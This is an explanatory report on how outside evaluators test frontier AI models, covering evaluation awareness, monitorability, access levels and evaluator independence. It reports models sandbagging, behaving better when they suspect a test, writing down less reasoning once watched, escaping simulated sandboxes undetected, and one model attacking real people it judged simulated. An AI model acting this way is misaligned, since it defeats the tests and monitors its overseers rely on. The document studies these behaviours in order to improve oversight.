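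These tests were meant to measure the models' capabilities, but they accidentally revealed something about how the models would behave. Anthropic later raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from very low to low. In October, METR tentatively agreed with the new rating but criticised the evidence for it.

### When a model suspects a test

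Evaluation awareness is when a model concludes, correctly or not, that it is in a test. Sandbagging is when a model performs below its real ability in a test. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments, and that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them.

Sandbagging is mainly a problem for capability tests, where a model that deliberately underperforms can look the same as one that lacks the ability. Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for propensity tests, because a model may behave well only when it suspects it is being tested.

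Suppose the bookshop owner's chatbot has learned to recognise her writing style, and it reveals endings to customers who ask but never to her. Her records would be accurate but almost useless for predicting what it tells customers. If the chatbot revealed an ending even to her, however, she would have good reason to worry about what it tells everyone else.

A hypothetical example shows how large this asymmetry can be. If a test catches 90% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, a clean result divides the odds that a model is unsafe by about ten, and a bad result multiplies them by 90. But if unsafe models recognise the test 80% of the time and behave well whenever they do, the test catches only 18% of them. A clean result then lowers the odds by just 17%, while a bad result still multiplies them by 18.

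Sandbagging, where a model hides an ability, has a similar effect. But a model can't demonstrate an ability it lacks unless it has memorised the answers or found them somewhere it was not supposed to look.

One objection is that awareness of being tested could also make bad results less reliable. A person who shoots opponents in a video game is not usually dangerous in real life, and a model that believes it is in a simulation might do things that it would never do to real people. The test would then wrongly flag more safe models.

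AISI's incident is a good reason not to rely on this excuse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the original test and studied the model's reasoning. As in the real incident, Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, and its justifications were invalid. It also frequently carried out attacks in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

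The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, although the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their findings also show that tests that only ask questions are limited, because a model may correctly describe an action as harmful and then take it anyway.

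### How much do the Mythos 5.2 results show?

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox and found that it used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). But the new model also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

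AISI's results raise the same concern. In 96% of runs of one of its tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model can consider this possibility without acting on it, just as an employee may suspect that a strange email is a security drill and still handle it as if it were real. In published principles quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic allows Claude to point out a suspected test but advises it to behave as if the consequences may be real. A model that always followed this advice could recognise every test without making the results less reliable. The 96% figure alone therefore does not show that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything.

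Some evidence, however, suggests that models can act differently when they are aware of being tested or watched. In Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, an investigator used tools to examine the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that this activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. 凤凰网 separately reports that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching.

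In a post, cheema objects that Anthropic reported how often awareness of being tested influenced a model's choice, but little or nothing about how the choice changed. If a model behaves better because it suspects a test, the test makes it look safer than it is. If it takes less care because nothing seems real, the test may make it look more dangerous than it is. The model might also remark that the situation looks artificial and carry on as before.

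The missing information matters because the rate in real use could be much higher than 3.1%. In the worst case, Mythos 5.2 never used anything from outside the sandbox when it suspected a test, and it would never suspect one in real use. All the bad behaviour would then have come from the scenarios where it didn't suspect a test. If it suspected a test in 43% of the scenarios, the rate in similar real situations would be 3.1% divided by 0.57, or about 5%. If it suspected a test in 96% of them, the rate would be 3.1% divided by 0.04, or about 78%.

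The two figures show that when a model suspects nearly every test, a low rate of bad behaviour means little without evidence that the suspicion doesn't affect how the model behaves. Neither figure estimates what the model really does, because the percentages come from different tests and the assumptions are extreme.

Comparing the models is slightly more reassuring. By Anthropic's measure, Mythos 5.2 had more awareness than Opus 5.5, but its sandbox result was nearly the same, so the extra awareness did not come with a clear fall in bad behaviour. But cheema quotes no awareness figure for Mythos 5, the model with the 39% rate, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the fall from 39% came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

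### More realistic tests

A test that looks exactly like ordinary use gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Work by Järviniemi and colleagues gives some support for building such tests, because their simulations reproduced the reasoning that Mythos 5 had shown in the real incident. A good simulation can therefore reveal how a model behaves outside it. But the researchers built theirs after the incident, when they knew what to look for, and reproducing a known failure is much easier than predicting a new one.

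Greater realism can also make a test more dangerous. A live internet connection makes a cyber test more realistic, but it also allowed Mythos 5 to affect real people. Realism also doesn't guarantee that a model will treat what it sees as real. Mythos 5 often concluded that the real people it was dealing with were part of a simulation.

The most realistic safe test of uplift is a trial like that of Hong and colleagues. Its results were very different from those of the question sets, but it took eight weeks of laboratory work and still left a wide range of possible effects.

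### Looking inside the model

Tools that examine a model's internal activity can reveal awareness of being tested that doesn't appear in its answers. Researchers could also use these tools to address cheema's objection, by reducing the internal signs of awareness, rerunning the same scenarios and checking whether the behaviour gets worse.

The tools are not yet reliable enough to certify that a model is safe. Bengio and colleagues write that current methods of explaining a model's internal workings require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead if misused. Anthropic's 43% figure could be wrong if the internal activity was misinterpreted or the judge made errors. For now, finding no signs of hidden awareness is a weak reason to trust a clean test result, though finding such signs is a good reason to distrust it.

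### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can catch failures that nobody thought to test for, because it covers the tasks people actually give a model. Anthropic's searches show that old records can reveal an incident months after it happened. But finding an incident later does not undo the harm, so a monitor also has to stop some actions before they take effect. Bengio and colleagues add that fixing a model after release without disrupting its users is difficult, and that current measures at that stage have limited effect.

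AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change, and warned that it could become harder. In its tests of new models, AISI then tracked the properties that make monitoring possible. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

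Models can now solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has less to examine when the model does not need to write it down.

AISI also asked models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them overall.

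AISI measured capability, whereas Anthropic's 3.1% measures propensity, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other. A model that rarely misbehaves may still be hard to catch when it does, so a developer who relies on monitoring needs both measurements.

The monitor was more effective against complicated attempts, catching nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, and OpenAI reports a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

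## How much access do outside evaluators need, and how much do they get?

What an outside evaluator can find depends on what the developer lets them do with the model, what it tells them about the model and how long it gives them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat these as three separate components of access. They conclude from published evaluation reports that outsiders get inconsistent access to models, limited information that they often cannot verify, and days rather than weeks to do the work.

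Plenty of one component of access does not make up for a lack of another. Suppose someone has secretly trained the bookshop owner's chatbot to reveal any ending when a message contains a certain three-word phrase, a hidden trigger that testers call a backdoor. An outside tester who can only send messages has to guess the phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives a trillion possible phrases, so a million guesses would cover only a millionth of them. An extra month or a copy of the owner's instructions would hardly help. A tester who can look inside the model has a much better chance of finding the backdoor.

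### What queries can show

Some evaluators get no access before release and have to test the public product. Its safeguards may hide what the model can do, and usage limits may keep the sample small. Any dangerous ability they find is already available to users.

Evaluators with black-box access can query a model and read its outputs but cannot examine its internals. They may still get much more access than a customer does. The developer may give them a helpful-only version (one trained without refusals), let them switch off the filters around the model, or provide snapshots from different stages of training.

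Charnock and colleagues also count access to a model's raw reasoning, the working it writes before it answers, as black-box access. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of this reasoning during METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 helped to show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and detected many cases of cheating. Scores alone would have been a poor guide to either, since a model that cheats successfully scores the same as one that solves the task.

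Evaluators may not be able to rely on a model's written reasoning for long, because newer models can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down. Evaluators would then need to see more of what happens inside the model.

### What a view of the internals adds

Grey-box access gives evaluators a limited view of a model's internals. It may include log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token.

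Suppose a sentence that reveals the murderer consists of three tokens, and the chatbot assigns them probabilities of 50%, 2% and 10% in turn. The chance of the whole sentence is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. A tester who can only query the chatbot needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the sentence at least once. A tester who can see the log-probabilities can work out the sentence's chance immediately by adding three numbers. The real risk is higher than one in 1,000 because the chatbot could also name the murderer in many other ways.

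Grey-box access may also let evaluators fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. A model that has learned to refuse a request may still be able to fulfil it, and a little extra training can reveal that ability. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning especially valuable for evaluating open-weight models and models that customers can fine-tune, because users could do the same.

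The internals also include activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a request. An evaluator can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise the activations that tend to accompany a certain behaviour, such as sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The probe could reveal sandbagging that does not appear in the model's written reasoning.

With white-box access, evaluators can change the model's activations as well as read them. They can also use gradients, which show how small changes to the model's internals or input would affect its output. An attacker with gradients can search for weaknesses methodically instead of guessing. Evaluators can also choose what the model is rewarded for when they retrain it, and test its filters separately.

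Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks on a model's internals uncovered dangerous abilities that prompting had not revealed. Altering the internals can also make rare failures easier to measure, and Angell and colleagues did this with importance sampling.

The evidence for white-box testing comes mainly from open-weight models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a closed model. White-box testing has clear advantages in principle, but nobody has publicly shown how much it would add to tests of the most capable closed models.

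### What evaluators need to know

An evaluator who doesn't know how the developer trained and set up the model may misread a result. For example, a chatbot might fail to answer a dangerous question because it lacks the knowledge or because a line in its instructions prevents it. Charnock and colleagues want developers to share information about their training data, their safeguards, their own test results and the set-up users will encounter.

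Developers can share each of these in more or less detail. For test results, the least they can offer is an assurance. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. It also answered an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Such answers take little effort to give and are useful, but the evaluator has to take the developer's word for them. At the next level, the developer describes its methods and sample sizes. At the fullest level, evaluators can read the complete reports and transcripts and look for mistakes.

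A disagreement about Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why the fuller version matters. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that METR had read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR used figures in the private report to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one indicator.

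The public statement was consistent with that estimate but left out how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The evaluators could not have obtained the figures behind that judgement by querying the models.

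### What more time allows

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing benchmarks and find obvious weaknesses, but rarely have time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat a test that went wrong.

In 2025, AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model showed low rates of deception, but Apollo was concerned that it might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Checking for this requires new scenarios and repeated runs, which are hard to fit into a few days.

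How much an evaluation can cover depends on how many people work on it as well as how many days they have. Charnock and colleagues assume the same staffing for short and long evaluations, so in their comparison a longer evaluation always means more expert hours. In practice, a developer could meet the 20-day standard even if the evaluator had only one person available.

### Three levels of access

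Charnock and colleagues combine the components into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, raw reasoning, training snapshots, a version without refusals, filters on or off | The model's instructions, topics in its training data, details of its safeguards, assurances about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk |
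| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, responses from the filters | Detailed test methods and the settings used in the product | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Full access to activations, gradients and filters, and retraining towards a goal the evaluator chooses | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation |

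The Code requires "appropriate" access without precisely defining it. It mentions three standards a company might use: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, and so regard AL1 as the minimum. They caution that meeting one of the first two standards may not be enough to comply, and that others may read the Code differently.

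By this reading, the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were too short to meet even the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

AL2 has the same minimum time as AL1, which is a weakness because fine-tuning a model and analysing log-probabilities take longer than sending it prompts. Charnock and colleagues themselves write that evaluators usually need more time to use deeper access. A company could therefore meet AL2 without giving evaluators enough time to use the tools it provides.

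Linking the minimum to current practice also lets companies justify a low standard if the rest of the industry has one too. The Code partly prevents this by setting a fixed number of days, but it sets no equivalent for access to the model.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible because they think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and expect existing safeguards to handle any that remain. Companies have also provided several parts of it before. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their filters, along with details of how the safeguards worked and their known weaknesses.

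### What evaluators have received

The public record for 2026 is incomplete. Evaluators often describe the material they saw, but rarely say how many days they had with a model before its release. Several of the best-documented exercises were not tests of a single new model.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, with access to an unredacted copy and other materials. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI,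 in which METR and Redwood Research also found vulnerabilities.

The table combines these cases with others already described. "Not given" means that the accounts used here do not include a length of time.

| Model or system | Evaluator | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Apollo Research and AISI | Model before release | Less than a week |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | Raw reasoning and checklist answers | Not given |
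| Best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (2026) | METR | Models with raw reasoning | Four-week assessment window |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | METR | Unredacted risk report and other materials | Not given; review came 29 days after the report |
| Anthropic's monitoring and security (2026) | One METR employee | Part of the internal systems | Three weeks |
| OpenAI's monitoring of internal agents (2026) | METR and Redwood Research | Exercise inside the company | Three weeks |
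| Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) | METR | Early snapshot | Not given; observations date from about seven weeks before release |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) | AISI | Pre-release versions, including one without safeguards | Not given |
| Pace of AI research at Anthropic (2026) | METR | Internal data, private risk report, about 15 interviews | 11 weeks |

The longer exercises suggest that access has improved since 2025, at least for METR. But they mostly covered a company's systems and internal evidence, so they do not show that evaluators now get 20 business days with each new model. None of the descriptions mentions white-box access.

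### Working inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about it and talk to staff. This lets them check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which depends on what its people do as well as on its models.

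Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive this access. The company said it wants to account for its decisions, but some of the relevant information could help malicious users or competitors, so it shows that information to evaluators instead of making it public. Anthropic also works with Accenture and SecureBio, and was in early talks with other organisations.

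Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

METR started working at the company before the announcement. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff put in roughly 140 working days, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed employees and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. By comparison, one employee's three-week exercise comes to 15 working days.

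In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. An evaluator who could only query finished models might have noticed the faster progress but would have had little basis for judging its cause.

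METR's employee-like access depended on Anthropic's continued agreement and did not include the right to investigate whatever METR considered important. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work, before METR had reached a conclusion on the matter.

### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at his company too. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 22 September OpenAI had published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would take part in pilots.

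Apollo Research's pilot is the longest of those with a published length. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them. The team will look for this in training, in tests and in OpenAI's own use of its models. OpenAI will provide training snapshots, test results, monitoring records and conversations with researchers.

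METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR can choose its own priorities within that run and test snapshots from it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms and welcomes the choice of organisations, but concludes that the pilots do not meet Altman's promise.

The third organisation, Transluce, agrees that its own pilot does not. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, at least one of which is for internal use only. The access includes raw reasoning, a selection of internal tests and many past transcripts. Transluce may ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers should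 be able to see the gaps in its access.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training. This may be the closest any of the pilots comes to white-box testing of a closed model. But the analysis is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Critics object mostly to the limits on talking to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to speak to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.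 An employee with a safety concern might reasonably stay silent because of this rule.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models.

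Both descriptions can be accurate. Limited access may be enough to answer a narrow question, such as whether a particular training run produced misaligned behaviour, but it is much less suitable for finding problems that nobody thought to include in the agreement. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, made this distinction when he said that embedded auditing would fail if OpenAI hired auditors "to do a specific job". Most of the work had barely begun by early December, so it is too soon to tell what the pilots will find.

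### Leaks, misuse and delay

Developers have sensible reasons to restrict access. An evaluator could leak a way past the safeguards, or use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues note that even log-probabilities can reveal commercial secrets, because someone can use them to work out a model's size and parts of its design. Access to activations and gradients makes this reverse engineering even easier.

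Attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

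Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can manage most of these risks. They discuss several techniques, which protect against different things.

A controlled interface keeps the model on the developer's servers. The evaluator sends instructions for an experiment, such as fine-tuning the model on certain examples, and receives only the results. This protects the weights from direct copying and still allows much grey-box and white-box testing. The interface does not stop anyone from analysing the log-probabilities it returns, so a developer may also need to limit and record queries.

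A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs agreed software on data its users cannot read. The developer could put in the model and the evaluator could put in the test questions, and only the agreed results would come out. Existing versions require everyone to be online at the same time, and the techniques must become more efficient before they work reliably on very large models.

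Zero-knowledge proofs could let a developer prove a statement about a model, for example that it produced a certain score, without revealing the model. This would help outsiders verify a reported result but not discover a danger the developer had never tested for.

The simplest solution for documents and conversations is to have evaluators work on site. Other industries use secure reading rooms, temporary accounts and records of who opened which file. Anthropic and OpenAI already provide company devices and workspace. On-site work makes files harder to copy, but evaluators still remember what they have learned. METR works with both companies, so its staff could unintentionally carry ideas from one to the other.

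METR's own rules address part of that problem. Its *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods.

All of these measures take up employees' time. Someone has to set up accounts, answer questions and check what information leaves the company, and the people who know how to do this may be busy preparing a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms so that the two sides do not have to negotiate everything from scratch.

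Longer tests can also delay a release. Twenty business days is four weeks, while Anthropic's last two generations of models came out about two months apart. Evaluators can avoid much of the delay by starting on an early snapshot, as METR did with Claude Mythos 5.2. But the model may change before release, so they would need a few more days to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

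On balance, security is a strong reason not to hand over weights but a fairly weak reason to refuse AL2, because a controlled interface can provide fine-tuning and log-probabilities without the weights leaving the company. For AL3, Charnock and colleagues rely largely on the experience of other industries. The comparison is imperfect because leaked financial accounts mainly harm the company that owns them, while leaked weights for a model that could help someone build a weapon would endanger the public, and nobody could take them back.

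### Why access is not evidence

Access helps an evaluator run better tests, but the evidence comes from those tests, so an evaluator can have full access to a model and still learn very little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title and discusses how to ensure that the results of access are useful.

Suppose, for illustration, that a black-box test catches 30% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A clean result then lowers the odds that a model is unsafe by about a quarter (multiplying them by 0.70 / 0.95). If access to the model's internals raises the share of unsafe models caught to 80%, with the same rate of false alarms, a clean result lowers the odds by almost four-fifths (multiplying them by 0.20 / 0.95). But if the evaluators don't know how to use the internals and still catch only 30%, a clean result lowers the odds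 by about a quarter, as it did without the access.

For most tests, nobody knows these percentages. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies do not usually make claims precise enough for an auditor to prove wrong. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the models to do well on them.

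METR's experience at Anthropic supports this concern. Much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The access was still valuable because it let METR find out that the evidence was ambiguous. Other outsiders cannot check METR's interpretation because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

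Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Apollo's pilot at OpenAI partly addresses this by starting from four claims that could turn out to be false. One is that models have not tried to undermine their alignment or control while OpenAI's staff were using them.

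Developers could also measure how much each level of access helps by planting a known flaw in a model and seeing which of two teams finds it, one with black-box access and the other with access to the internals. Both teams should have the same time and staff. If the team with access to the internals does no better, the developer has little reason to take on the extra security risk. If that team finds flaws that the other misses, a black-box test that finds no flaws should count for less.

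## Who evaluates frontier AI, and how independent are they?

The outside evaluators of frontier AI are government institutes, specialist research organisations and commercial firms. Most of the research organisations have few business ties to the developers, but they have few staff. Large consultancies could supply many more people, but several already sell AI services in partnership with the companies whose models they might test. The British and American government institutes don't need the developers' money but rely on their cooperation.

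*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders check AI less rigorously than they check consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. It also argues that publishing more information cannot solve the problem alone, because many safety details are legitimately confidential. The public therefore has to be able to trust the outsiders who see them.

### The evaluators

AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government gave £100 million in 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have knowledge that private evaluators find hard to acquire. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says governments have deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, which helps them test specific attacks and defences.

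A taxpayer-funded institute has no fees to lose if it criticises a model. But its government may want AI companies to open offices in the country or supply its departments, so the institute may still have a reason to be lenient.

The best-known research organisations have different specialities. METR studies what models can do without human help and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Apollo Research looks for covert misbehaviour, SecureBio works on biological risks, and Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave. Twelve research organisations belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, an association that promotes independent evaluation.

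Among commercial firms, the consultancy Accenture has the largest announced role. Booz Allen, an American defence and technology contractor, also evaluates AI for its clients. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports a complaint from its head of AI, Eric Syphard, that many existing evaluations look only at performance and leave out, for example, how often a model writes software with security flaws and how much its responses vary. Booz Allen would benefit from demand for broader tests, but the complaint fits what Bengio and colleagues found about benchmarks.

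### Are there enough people?

Demand for outside testing is growing quickly. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. In September, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, writes that few outside organisations can do assessments that are rigorous, secure and suited to their purpose. Evaluators also design their studies differently, so one organisation often cannot build on another's results.

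METR's recent work gives an idea of how many people evaluation needs. Its assessment of the pace of AI research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, and covered one question at one company. Suppose Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each had a team of that size working all year on each of five risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. That would take 50 people (2.5 × 4 × 5). A second team to check each result would bring the total to 100.

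Even a hundred qualified evaluators are hard to find, though that is a small number for a large industry. An evaluator has to know how to get the best performance out of a model, recognise when it may be reacting to the test, and understand biology or computer security well enough to judge the result. People with these skills can probably earn much more at a developer. Many evaluators have worked at one, which makes them better at the job but gives outsiders a reason to doubt their independence.

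Money might soon no longer be the main obstacle. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, which together averages at least $400 million a year. Each year's spending would be roughly three times what Britain initially gave its taskforce. At $500,000 a year per specialist, $400 million would pay for 800 people. The companies are not bound to spend this money, and some of it may go on software or training, but a small part would cover the 100 people in the example. The harder problem is that Anthropic, one of the two funders, is also the company being evaluated.

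### What independence consists of

Suppose the bookshop owner pays a firm £500 to test whether her chatbot gives away endings, and the same firm runs her website for £20,000 a year. If it reports a lot of spoilers and she takes offence, it could lose a contract worth 40 times its testing fee each year. The firm's staff may be honest, but they know this when they decide whether an ambiguous answer counts as a spoiler.

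The firm would not be fully independent even if it tested the chatbot for free. The owner could still forbid it to try Morse code, remove parts of its report or decline to invite it back, and the person running the test might be her brother. A customer who reads "independently tested" on the website has no way of knowing any of this.

People often argue about whether an evaluator is independent as if the answer were yes or no. It is more useful to check each source of influence separately:

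- who owns the evaluator, and who pays it
- what other business it does with the developer
- who chooses the questions and who controls the final text
- who can redact the report
- what the developer can do to an evaluator whose findings it dislikes
- whether the people involved have personal ties to the developer

Pressure on an evaluator can make its clean reports less believable without weakening its reports of problems. Suppose that an evaluator under no pressure reports a problem with 80% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones. A clean report divides the odds that a model is unsafe by almost five (0.95 / 0.20). Now suppose that pressure leads the evaluator to leave out a quarter of the problems it finds, whether or not they are real. It then reports a problem with 60% of unsafe models and 3.75% of safe ones. A clean report divides the odds by only 2.4, but a report of a problem still multiplies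 them by 16.

Readers should therefore discount reassurance, but not criticism, from an evaluator that depends on the developer. The opposite applies to an evaluator that could gain from raising the alarm.

### Five conditions for embedded evaluators

On 18 September 2026, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what evaluators working inside a developer would need in order to be credible. More than 100 people signed the open letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They want developers to meet at least five conditions:

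1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent. They have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Developers do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and never make a payment depend on what they find.
2. Each developer brings in several organisations with different expertise. Evaluators may say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
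3. Evaluators are open about their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact their reports only through a process with a time limit, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Developers cannot punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will continue after a critical report.
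5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The first condition allows a developer to pay its evaluator, as long as the payment does not depend on the findings. A fixed fee would be acceptable, but the evaluator may still hope that the developer will hire it again, which is why the fourth condition matters.

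The signatories include staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who have an interest in the ban on other significant business because it would exclude some of their organizations' competitors. The ban is still sensible, and US law has imposed a similar one on financial auditors since 2002.

### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

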